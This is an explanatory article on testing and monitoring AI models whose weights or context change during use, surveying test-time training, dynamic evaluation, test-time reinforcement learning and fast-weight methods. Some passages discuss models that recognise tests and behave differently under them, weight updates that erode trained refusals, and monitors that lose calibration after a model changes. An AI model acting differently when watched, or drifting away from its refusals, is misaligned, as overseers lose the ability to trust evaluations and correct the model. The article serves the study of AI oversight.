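# Oversight of AI models that adapt during use

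## What safety testing assumes about a released model

Oversight of AI models that adapt during use means testing, auditing and monitoring models whose behaviour can keep changing after release. Most of these are large language models, which write by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far, then picking one and adding it to the text. Researchers designed most methods for checking these models on the assumption that a model stops learning when its training ends. Several techniques now let a model keep adjusting to the people and documents it works with, some by changing the model itself and others by changing only the text it takes as input.

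### Weights, context and activations

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have many billions of them. The context is the text the model processes when it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, any documents a user has attached, and the conversation so far. The model computes its answer from the context through a stack of layers that multiply and add, and the intermediate numbers these layers produce are called activations. Activations depend on both the weights and the context, so a different input gives different activations even when the weights stay the same.

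Training changes the weights in small moves. The developer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For text prediction the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A gradient step then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(θ) for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for a small step size. Training a large model takes a great many of these steps.

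Updating every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often leave the main weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, meaning the thin side of each small matrix is 8 wide, adds 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many.

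A model's behaviour can also change without a gradient step. A model shown three examples of an invented date format will usually write the fourth date the same way. This is in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged.

### From training to release

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan describes the standard pipeline as pre-training on text from across the internet, then post-training to get desirable behaviour, often by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that people or other models rate well). Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, may follow, and then training stops. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the whole sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss. Developers may collect feedback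 from users after release, but they use it for the next version, which goes through its own tests.

The results of those tests are closely tied to the state of the model when it was tested. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to get hazardous DNA sequences past the screening that synthesis companies use. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the model refused only 2.1% of these requests when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were off, though earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this on October 30. OpenAI sent updated configurations on November 6, and the new variant, which had the same model name, refused 100%. SecureBio submitted its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the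 model to the public four days later.

Evaluators therefore specify which snapshot, or saved state of the weights, they tested. METR (2026), an independent group that measures AI capabilities, published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 when Anthropic released it on November 9, but the observations date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, reports results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Outside evaluators may get other iterations, with harmlessness training, without it, or some of each.

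### What each practice takes to be fixed

Testing before release is only one of the practices that lean on the freeze.

| Practice | What it involves | What it takes to be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and red-teaming | Evaluators set tasks, or attack the model with prompts, to find out what it can and will do | The tested model is the one users get |
| System cards | The developer publishes an account of a version's training, test results and safeguards | One description fits the version throughout its life |
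| Refusal training | Post-training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The refusals stay in the weights |
| Data filtering and unlearning | The developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, or trains the model to lose it | What the developer removed stays out |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | Researchers read properties such as truthfulness from activations | A direction inside the model keeps its meaning |
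| Output monitors | A separate program flags suspect answers or reasoning | The model still behaves like the one on which the developer calibrated the monitor |

The assumption in the first row is only approximately true, even for a model with frozen weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the usual test set as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real user prompts that evaluators choose because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. It proposes running the candidate model on a representative sample of real conversations instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses "evaluability" to mean that pre-release results carry over to the deployed model. A frozen model can lack this property, for instance if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The conditions in which it is used also change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems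 in the Wild* (2026) lists shifting data, users who alter their behaviour in response to the system, and unplanned uses.

A model also differs from the system that serves it, which adds standing instructions, classifiers and sometimes a router that sends a request to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers evaluated Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the model refused some of their test prompts, and others went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI warned in its system card for GPT-4.5 that production figures "may vary slightly" with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt. These differences are modest, and the developer introduces them deliberately.

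Some safety tests do change the model's weights. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risks. That test covers a deliberate, one-off change rather than the changes that months of ordinary use might cause.

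Refusal training and outside classifiers both stop harmful answers, but a classifier is a separate program with its own weights. Anthropic explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in such safeguards. A trained refusal is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry or Python, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that no barrier separates the two.

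Data filtering removes documents before pre-training so that the model never learns from them. Unlearning applies extra gradient steps to a finished model to try to suppress a body of knowledge. With either method, the knowledge has to stay out of the context as well as the weights, because a user can paste a missing document back in.

Probes and sparse autoencoders are used to analyze a model's internal activations. The activations at a chosen layer form a vector h, which is a long list of numbers. A linear probe learns a direction w and an offset b from labelled examples, computes w·h + b for each new input, and classifies the input as, say, "truthful" when the result is positive. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … without labels and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate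 it. Both tools learn their directions from a model with one particular set of weights, and they keep using those directions even if the weights later change.

Interpretability tools already inform release decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice Mythos made. Probes can also run after release, and Chan notes that they perform about as well as language-model classifiers at a fraction of the cost.

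A developer might set an output monitor's threshold by running the released model on ordinary requests and choosing a level at which one answer in a thousand triggers the alarm. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, makes a broader point about monitors, including those that read a model's written reasoning. Developers use evaluations before deployment to decide which inputs to filter and which patterns to flag.

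### Three levels of adaptation

The same paper represents a changing system with an internal state z, which may include earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). If z never changes, the same input always gives the same distribution, regardless of who asks or when. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it meets this condition. This is a stricter standard than frozen weights, since an ordinary chatbot has frozen weights but its answers depend on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation.

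They then sort adaptation by which part of z changes. A coding assistant, an example the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also uses, can show all three levels. Suppose a software team sends every database query through an in-house function that checks for malicious input, but the assistant keeps calling the database directly.

In the first case, a developer tells the assistant about the rule. The correction is now part of the context, so the assistant follows it for the rest of the session. In a new session the next morning, it calls the database directly again.

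The second level adds an external store. The assistant writes the rule to a notes file, and the system loads that file into the context at the start of each session. Memory features in chat applications work roughly like this, and so does retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the context. The weights still do not change, but the effect can be considerable. Anthropic reported that persistent file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play at the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's.

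At the third level, the system changes the model's weights. Each time a developer accepts, rejects or rewrites a suggestion, the system takes gradient steps on that feedback. After enough steps, the assistant uses the in-house function without a note or reminder. Pacchiardi and colleagues say the first two levels are already widely used and the third is being actively researched.

A single product can combine the levels. It can keep the second and third separate for each user or pool them across users. If it pools them, one team's corrections change what every other team gets.

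### Persistence, size and readability

How much an overseer should care about an adaptation depends on more than which part of the system changed. Three other properties matter, and the first is how long the change lasts, which can be one answer, one session or all later sessions. The part that changed does not determine this. Pacchiardi and colleagues define weight adaptation as something that carries over between sessions, but their summary of the paper lists test-time training as an example. That method updates weights on the input at hand, and a system can discard the update as soon as it has answered. A line in a notes file, by contrast, may remain for years without any change to the weights.

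The size of the change is harder to pin down. An evaluator can measure the distance between the weights θ before and after the change, or give the model the same prompts at both times and compare the answers. The distance is easy to compute, but comparing answers is closer to what an evaluator wants to know. The two measures may disagree, since a small shift in the weights might matter a great deal for one kind of request and hardly at all for the rest. The largest change the design permits also matters for oversight, in addition to the changes seen so far. The length of the context window limits what a session can add. The number of weights the system may update, and the size and number of its update steps, limit how far the weights can move.

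The biggest advantage of the coding assistant's notes file is that a reviewer can read it, find the line about database queries and delete it if it is wrong. The corresponding weight update is a long list of small numerical differences, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A reviewer can still read the feedback behind each update if the developer logs it. Even with a notes file, reading a note is easier than foreseeing its effects. The instruction "always use the in-house function" is clear, but what the assistant does when the function is broken could still surprise a reviewer.

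### Adaptation and new versions

Released models also change in a more familiar way, through frequent updates by their developers. OpenAI updated two of its models in October 2026 and published a separate system card for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Anthropic issued version 5.1 of Claude Fable and Mythos on September 1 and announced version 5.2 on November 9. Sometimes developers update a model without changing its name. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI cautioned that its comparison scores for older live models came from their latest versions and might differ from the scores at launch.

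Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new releases, or fine-tuning that a user sets up, as adaptation during use, because both are one-off events that somebody decides on. The systems that concern them change automatically and continuously through experience. If the coding assistant's maker gathers six months of corrections, trains a second version on them, tests it and ships it, that is a version update. The assistant would be adapting during use if the same corrections went into its weights as developers made them, even if the weights ended up much the same.

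Some cases fall in between, such as a model that retrains every night and goes live after a brief automatic check. The frequency of updates matters, and so does the number of separate models. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute, which would come to 720,000 updates a day. For a nightly model, the useful questions are whether anyone tests the new weights before users get them and whether that test can stop the release.

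## Methods that update a model's weights during use

A system that changes its own weights during use needs training data, and users rarely supply correct answers. Most methods therefore train on the text the system is reading, the examples in a prompt, or the system's own output. Researchers were doing this with small neural networks more than a decade before chatbots became mass-market products.

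### Dynamic evaluation

Dynamic evaluation means continuing to train a language model on the text it is reading, so that it predicts the rest of that text better. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2010, with a gradient step after every word. Others used it in passing until *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) studied it in depth.

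They cut a long text into short segments, five words each in their word-level tests. The model predicts the first segment with its trained weights, and its errors give a loss. A gradient step on that loss changes the weights, and the model predicts the next segment with the new ones. Every prediction comes before the model trains on the answer, so the score is fair. Krause and colleagues also added a pull back towards the original weights:

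θ_i = θ_{i−1} − η ∇L(s_i) + λ(θ_g − θ_{i−1})

Here s_i is the segment the model has just read, θ_g is the weights from the original training, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The pull makes old adaptations fade, which suits a text whose topic keeps changing. It also limits drift, because if no single gradient step moves the weights more than a distance d, they stay within d/λ of where they started.

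The usual score for such models is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. On a set of Wikipedia articles, dynamic evaluation cut the perplexity of a strong model from 66.1 to 44.3. On *Wall Street Journal* text the drop was smaller, from 57.7 to 51.1.

*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) extended the method to Transformers, the design behind most current language models. A Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer that gathers information from earlier tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of two or three weight matrices, that then processes each token's activations separately. Attention can use only the tokens inside a limited window, but gradient steps can store some information from tokens outside it in the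 model's weights. Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) call this "memory in weights" in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*.

One experiment used a sequence of 11.8 million tokens made by joining 100 books. A model with frozen weights had an average loss of 2.26 per token. Updating the weights continuously lowered the loss to 2.23, and also resetting them at the start of each book lowered it to 2.20. Without resets, the model often did worse than the frozen one just after a new book began, probably because it had specialised in the previous books.

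Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested what these gradient steps store in newer models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. To keep the method minimal, Saka took one step per 128 tokens, updated only the output matrices of the MLPs in the last quarter of blocks, used a 2K-token attention window, and reset the weights for each document. In models with ordinary attention, the loss fell by 5–8%. The smallest model improved on all 98 books in its test, although the updated weights moved by only 0.19% of their size. On 20 of those books, giving the frozen model 32K tokens of context instead of 2K hardly changed its loss (3.091 against 3.093), while updating the weights lowered it to 2.922.

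On eight long-document question-answering benchmarks, however, cutting the context to fit the window lowered the frozen model's scores by between 6 and 50 points, and updating on the whole document first recovered none of that loss. Saka concludes that the updates pick up style and vocabulary rather than retrievable facts. The effect also shrank to under 1% in hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with layers that already rewrite an internal matrix as they process text.

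Saka then tried to store specific facts by taking repeated gradient steps on sentences that stated them. The model recalled 30% of the facts in a chat, compared with 80% when they were in its context, and its score on a school mathematics test fell by 36 to 38 points. A different training objective worked much better. The model first answered questions with a conclusion in its prompt, and was then trained to give the same answers without the prompt. It matched its in-context performance, and its mathematics score did not change. Both kinds of update moved the weights by a comparable relative amount, so an overseer who measured only that distance would have missed the difference in performance.

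### One weight, two behaviours

A gradient step on one text can alter a model's behaviour on an unrelated request, because the same weights serve both. An invented model with a single weight w is enough to show the arithmetic. The chance it gives to the token that actually comes next is sigmoid(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss is −log sigmoid(w), and with a step size of 1 the gradient step becomes

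w_new = w + (1 − sigmoid(w))

The weight w starts at 0, and the same token appears twice. Suppose that w also affects another request, which the model refuses with probability sigmoid(2 − w).

| Observations so far | w | Chance of the observed token | Chance of refusing the other request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Neither observation involved refusing, but the refusal rate fell because the two behaviours share a weight. This example illustrates shared weights and is not a measurement of any real model. The rate fell rather than rose only because of the minus sign in sigmoid(2 − w). With a plus sign, the same two steps would have raised it to 0.95. In a model with billions of weights, an update could make any given refusal more or less likely, or have an effect too small to notice.

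### Training on one input before answering it

Test-time training originally meant adapting a model to a single input before the model answers it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed it for image recognition in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. A new photograph has no label, so they needed a training task whose correct answers were known without one. They rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle.

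The network has shared lower layers and two branches, one that identifies the object and one that predicts how the image has been rotated. For each photograph, the system updates the shared layers with ten gradient steps on the rotation task. The object branch then makes its prediction, and the system discards the update. On seven kinds of object in video frames, average accuracy rose from 42.4% to 45.2%. An online version takes one step per image and keeps each update. It more than tripled accuracy on many types of heavily corrupted photographs, while accuracy on clean ones fell by 0.1%.

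Training a network on a picture-rotation task can help it recognise dogs. In a simplified mathematical setting, Sun and colleagues show that such training helps when the gradients of the two tasks are correlated, so that a step which improves one also tends to improve the other. The one-weight model is a case where the two tasks conflict. Sun and colleagues count forgetting as an advantage of the online version, since the model can drop whatever it no longer needs for the current images. That is reasonable for a classifier that sees only foggy photographs, but a chatbot that receives a long run of harmless requests might forget to refuse harmful ones.

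Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) applied test-time training to language models in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Their main test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from two to seven pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. To get more training data from so few pairs, the researchers held out each pair in turn for the model to predict from the others, then added rotated, flipped and recoloured copies, for up to 250 examples per puzzle. They trained a separate low-rank adapter on each puzzle and used it only for that puzzle.

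The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on similar puzzles rose from 5% to 29% on 80 tasks. The model solved 16 fewer tasks without the transformed copies, and 7 fewer when all puzzles shared one adapter. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 53.0% on the full public validation set. The gain was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, where accuracy rose from 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt to 57.8% when the model was trained on them.

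Most prompts contain no worked examples, but a model can still train on their text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a system that writes the user's prompt into small matrices inside some of the model's MLPs before the model starts to answer. Each write updates a matrix so that it better maps the activations at one position to the internal state the model computes at the next position. An extra round of pre-training prepares the model for these writes.

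### TTT-E2E

Full attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the cost per token grows with the length of the context. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limit attention to the most recent 8K tokens and use gradient steps to carry information from further back. Their method, TTT-E2E, differs from dynamic evaluation mainly in that training prepares the model for the updates.

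The system reads the context in batches of b tokens and takes one step per batch:

W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

W stands for the weights that may change, ℓ_t is the loss on predicting token t, and the sum runs over the tokens in batch i. The main experiments use batches of 1K tokens, so a 128K-token context produces 128 updates. Larger batches made predictions worse, while smaller ones made training unstable and left the hardware underused. The attention window has to be at least as long as a batch because the weights update only at the end of each batch, and until then the model can use earlier tokens in the batch only through attention.

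Ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they stand. Dynamic evaluation then starts changing those weights, although nothing in their training took the changes into account. For TTT-E2E, the developers run the updates on every training text exactly as they would during use, and they choose the starting weights W_0 that give the lowest loss along the way:

L(W_0) = (1/T) · Σ_i Σ_t ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

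T is the length of the text, and the inner sum covers the tokens in batch i. Ordinary training would use ℓ_t(W_0) instead of ℓ_t(W_{i−1}). Each W_{i−1} comes from gradient steps that began at W_0, so minimising this loss requires gradients of gradients. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In a toy model without attention, updating from ordinarily trained weights did only slightly better than not updating, while updating from meta-learned weights did almost as well as full attention.

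Meta-learning also changes what the starting weights are optimised for. Tandon and colleagues found that their model beat full attention even on the first 1K tokens, before its first update. They suggest that a frozen model's weights must suit every position in a long context, while their model's weights need to suit only the current batch, because they will be updated for later batches. An evaluator who tests W_0 with updates switched off is therefore testing the model in a condition its developers did not optimise it for.

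The method updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Updating the attention, embedding or normalisation layers as well made training unstable. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers stored too little for the method to keep pace with full attention as contexts grew. Six layers were enough, and twelve did about as well. Each updated block also has a second, fixed MLP to protect what the model learned in pre-training. The developers shrank the MLPs throughout the network to keep the total number of parameters the same.

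The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. TTT-E2E predicted text better than full attention at context lengths up to 128K tokens, and its advantage held as the context grew. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two popular designs with a fixed-size memory, fell behind. On an H100 chip, TTT-E2E processed a 128K context 2.7 times faster than full attention. NVIDIA's summary of the work, *Reimagining LLM Memory*, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens, but the comparisons of prediction quality stop at 128K.

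TTT-E2E was poor at exact recall. In a test that required finding a passkey hidden in a 128K-token text, it succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. That 6% is almost exactly the share of the text that fits in its 8K attention window, and its scores at 16K, 32K and 64K also closely match the share inside the window. The updates therefore seem to have contributed nothing to finding the key, which agrees with Saka's result on much simpler updates. Text can shift a model's predictions without the model being able to quote it, so questioning a model may not reveal what it has absorbed.

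TTT-E2E also trains on its own output, taking a gradient step on each 1K tokens it generates. To test this, Tandon and colleagues had TTT-E2E and a full-attention model each continue a book for 8K tokens, then scored the text with a separate language model. TTT-E2E's text scored as more predictable. They also read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. But these were base models, with no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the experiments can't show whether the fixed MLP would protect trained refusals as well as general knowledge.

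The other weakness is slow training. At 8K tokens, the length at which most pre-training happens, training is 3.4 times slower than for full attention because standard attention software doesn't support gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an ordinary pre-trained Transformer instead, but they had not yet tried this.

### Updating existing models in place

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, do start from existing models. They leave the architecture alone and treat the last matrix of each chosen MLP, W_down, as the part that changes. After each chunk of text, the system adds a correction:

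W_down ← W_down + η V̂ᵀZ

Z holds the activations that enter the matrix, one row per token, and V̂ holds the outputs the matrix should learn to produce from them. The update is a gradient step on a simple similarity score, so it needs no backward pass through the rest of the network.

V̂ determines what the matrix stores. Suppose a text gives a name followed by a phone number, and later repeats the name. Many earlier methods trained the matrix to reproduce the current token, which associates the name with itself. Feng and colleagues build V̂ from the tokens that follow, which associates the name with the number. They prove that, if different tokens have nearly unrelated internal representations, this kind of update raises the expected score of the correct continuation and barely changes the scores of the others. Training the matrix to reproduce the current token does almost nothing to raise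 the correct continuation's score.

The model needs further training before it can use the corrections, about 35 billion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to a copy that does not update during use. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the updating model scored 78.7% against the copy's 74.3% at 64K tokens, and 77.0% against 74.8% at 128K. At 4K it scored slightly lower, 96.1% against 96.6%. The gains at 64K were 2.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.7 for a 14-billion-parameter one. *Select-TTT* (2026) extends the method by making the updates selective, depending on the query.

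### Rewarding the majority answer

Models can also learn during use from signals other than text prediction. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. The model answers the same question 64 times, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Each attempt that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If 30 attempts give 12, 20 give 15 and the rest vary, the model is trained towards 12 whether or not 12 is right.

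Zuo and colleagues applied this to whole benchmarks without using the answer keys. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Trained models could beat the majority vote of the original model, because the votes improve as the model does. But on graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

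More attempts per question don't help when the model's most common answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quantifies this for questions with two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the majority of m attempts is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). If each is right with probability at most 1/2 − γ, the majority is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). With 64 attempts, the majority is wrong in fewer than 1 case in 100 if the model is right 70% of the time, but in more than 99 if it is right 30% of the time. When the model is usually wrong, extra attempts make a wrong label even more likely. On competition problems, however, a correct answer can win with a small share of the vote because wrong numerical answers are spread across many values.

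*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the resulting failure, in which training on a mistaken consensus reinforces the mistake. One remedy is to get the reward from outside the model. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each problem and trained on them by reinforcement learning. It wrote its proofs in a formal language that software can check, so it did not need a vote.

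### Agents that train as they work

An agent (a model that takes a series of actions towards a goal) builds up a record of what it tried and what happened. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) updates a temporary adapter on that record every five steps. The training text is the agent's own reasoning and actions, the observations it gets back, or a summary written in a separate model call.

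Each update changes the agent that produces the next training text, so a stuck agent trains on its own repeated failures and becomes more likely to repeat them. Wang and colleagues noticed that the training text in failed episodes became repetitive early and stayed repetitive, so they gave less weight to tokens in phrases that had already appeared in earlier updates. On simulated household tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 50.7% of the time without updates, 53.1% with plain updates on its own text, and 55.7% when repeated phrases were given less weight. For a 12-billion-parameter model, plain updates on observations brought no gain (21.7%, against 22.4% without updates), but the weighted version reached 25.0%. A score for this repetition may also help overseers, since a program can compute it from the training text without examining the weights.

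Wang and colleagues reset the adapter after each episode. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego kept it from one task to the next in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). Their agent worked through 109 tasks in four environments, such as a code repository and a database. They scored it on each task before it learned from that task, so any gain came from earlier tasks. With neither memory nor updates, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it to 51.6%.

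So most of the benefit came from the context, which a reviewer can read. But the weight updates also improved the agent's habits. When it could see past attempts, it often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying its work, and reinforcement learning helped restore both steps. The rewards in this experiment came from the environments' own graders, such as software tests, and an agent in an ordinary office would seldom have such graders.

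### What the system resets and what it keeps

| Work | What changes | Training signal | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | All weights | Text just read | The whole sequence, with gradual fading |
| Sun and colleagues, standard version | Shared lower layers | Rotations of one image | One prediction |
| Sun and colleagues, online version | Shared lower layers | Rotations of each new image | All later images |
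| Akyürek and colleagues | An adapter | Examples in one puzzle | One puzzle |
| Tandon and colleagues | Some MLPs | Context and the model's own output | One sequence |
| Feng and colleagues | Output matrices of some MLPs | Context | One document |
| Wang and colleagues | An adapter | Record of the agent's work | One episode |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | An adapter | Scores and feedback from the environment | All later tasks in the stream |
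| Zuo and colleagues | The model's weights | Majority answers | Until someone restores the old weights |

Resetting the weights makes oversight much easier. In the one-weight example, setting w back to 0 restores the refusal rate to exactly 0.88, however w changed during use. But a reset can't undo what the adapted model has already done, such as sending a message or saving a note that a later session will load.

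Performance alone doesn't always favour resetting the weights. Resetting helped Rannen-Triki and colleagues because each new book differed from the last, but keeping the updates helped Sun and colleagues because successive images had the same kind of corruption. A company's codebase or a single user's correspondence is more like the images than the books, so developers will probably want to keep the updates in the products that gain most from them.

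### The cost of separate weights

Providers keep language models affordable by processing many users' requests together on one shared copy of the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay on these methods, points out that this doesn't work when each user has separate weights. Separate weights also need more storage. In Saka's recipe, 453 million of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights can change, which take up about 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million users would need about 900 terabytes. However, ordinary serving also stores data for each conversation, and that data grows as the conversation gets longer, while a set of updated weights stays the same size.

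Adapters reduce the problem considerably. Wang and colleagues served 16 agents at once, each with its own adapter on a shared model, and the work took 1.9 times as long as without updates. Saka's gradient steps made reading a document take 1.34 to 1.49 times as long. These slowdowns are tolerable for a company assistant that saves hours of skilled work, but harder to justify for a free chatbot.

### Which products do this

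When *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared, no frontier model could learn by updating its weights during use. The memory features in Claude and ChatGPT only add to the context. The essay predicted that in early uses, providers would compute updates offline and share them among many customers. It described companies paying for their own continually updated model as the most interesting possibility.

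Research from later in the year suggests that the practice was still uncommon. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), from September, describes updating an agent's weights as far less explored than adapting its context, and attributes this to scarce data and the difficulty of implementing and inspecting the updates. The Apple experiment in November used an open 9-billion-parameter model in a research setting. These studies are indirect evidence about products, and they would not reveal a developer that had quietly begun updating weights late in 2026. Some developers retrain a shared model on live user interactions, but every user gets the same new version.

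Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use these methods without waiting for a commercial product. The code for TTT-E2E and In-Place Test-Time Training is public, and so is the serving software that Wang and colleagues used to swap adapters while a model runs. Saka's whole study, 131 runs on models of up to 27 billion parameters, took about 19 GPU-hours on two H100 chips.

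## Fast weights and in-context learning

The methods in the previous section all change the trained weights. A model can also learn while those weights stay fixed, as long as it can store information from its input elsewhere. Some models have an extra matrix for this purpose and update it with every token. An ordinary Transformer keeps the earlier tokens in its context, which can change its answers just as much.

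### Slow and fast weights

Fast weights multiply activations as ordinary weights do, but the model computes them from its input as it reads. Researchers call the ordinary trained weights slow weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace the idea to the early 1980s. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network with two sets of weights that added together and learned at different rates. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's systems of 1991 and 1992, a slow network learned by gradient descent how to change the fast weights of another network.

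For each input, Schmidhuber's slow network produces two vectors, which researchers now call a key k and a value v. It adds their outer product vkᵀ to the fast matrix W. The outer product is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i times k_j. Multiplying the outer product by k gives back v if k has length 1, so W works as a memory that looks up values by key.

Attention in a Transformer also uses keys and values. Each token gets a key, a value and a query, all computed with slow weights. The layer compares the current query q with every earlier key, and a function called softmax turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. Without softmax, the output is simply

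y = Σ v_s (k_s · q) = (Σ v_s k_sᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a fast weight matrix, W. For each new token, the layer can update it with W ← W + vkᵀ and then discard the token. This is linear attention, and Schlag and colleagues point out that, apart from a normalising step, it is the same as Schmidhuber's design from three decades earlier. Unlike full attention, it needs the same amount of computation per token however long the text is.

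A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of associations. Two associations stay separate if their keys are orthogonal (at right angles), and keys with d dimensions allow at most d orthogonal directions. Schlag and colleagues argue that once a text has more than d associations, lookups return mixtures of values.

### The delta rule and interference

Schlag and colleagues replaced simple addition with an update that corrects errors:

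W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The layer first looks up Wk, the value the matrix W currently returns for the key k. It then writes only the difference between the new value v and Wk, scaled by β, a number between 0 and 1. The slow weights compute β separately for each token, so training determines which tokens the layer writes strongly. This update is the delta rule, which dates from 1960, and the resulting model is called DeltaNet. The update is also a gradient step of size β on the loss ½‖Wk − v‖², so a DeltaNet layer trains a very small model as it processes text.

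Suppose W is a single row of two numbers, initially (0, 0), and β is 1. The layer stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0), then the value 1 under the key (0.6, 0.8).

| After this step | W | First key returns | Second key returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Store 3 under (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.8 |
| Store 1 under (0.6, 0.8) | (2.52, −0.64) | 2.52 | 1 |

Before the second write, the second key returns 1.8 because it partly overlaps with the first. The error is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the layer adds −0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to W. The second key now returns exactly 1, but the first returns 2.52 instead of 3. If the second key had been (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the first, W would have become (3, 1) and both keys would have returned their exact values.

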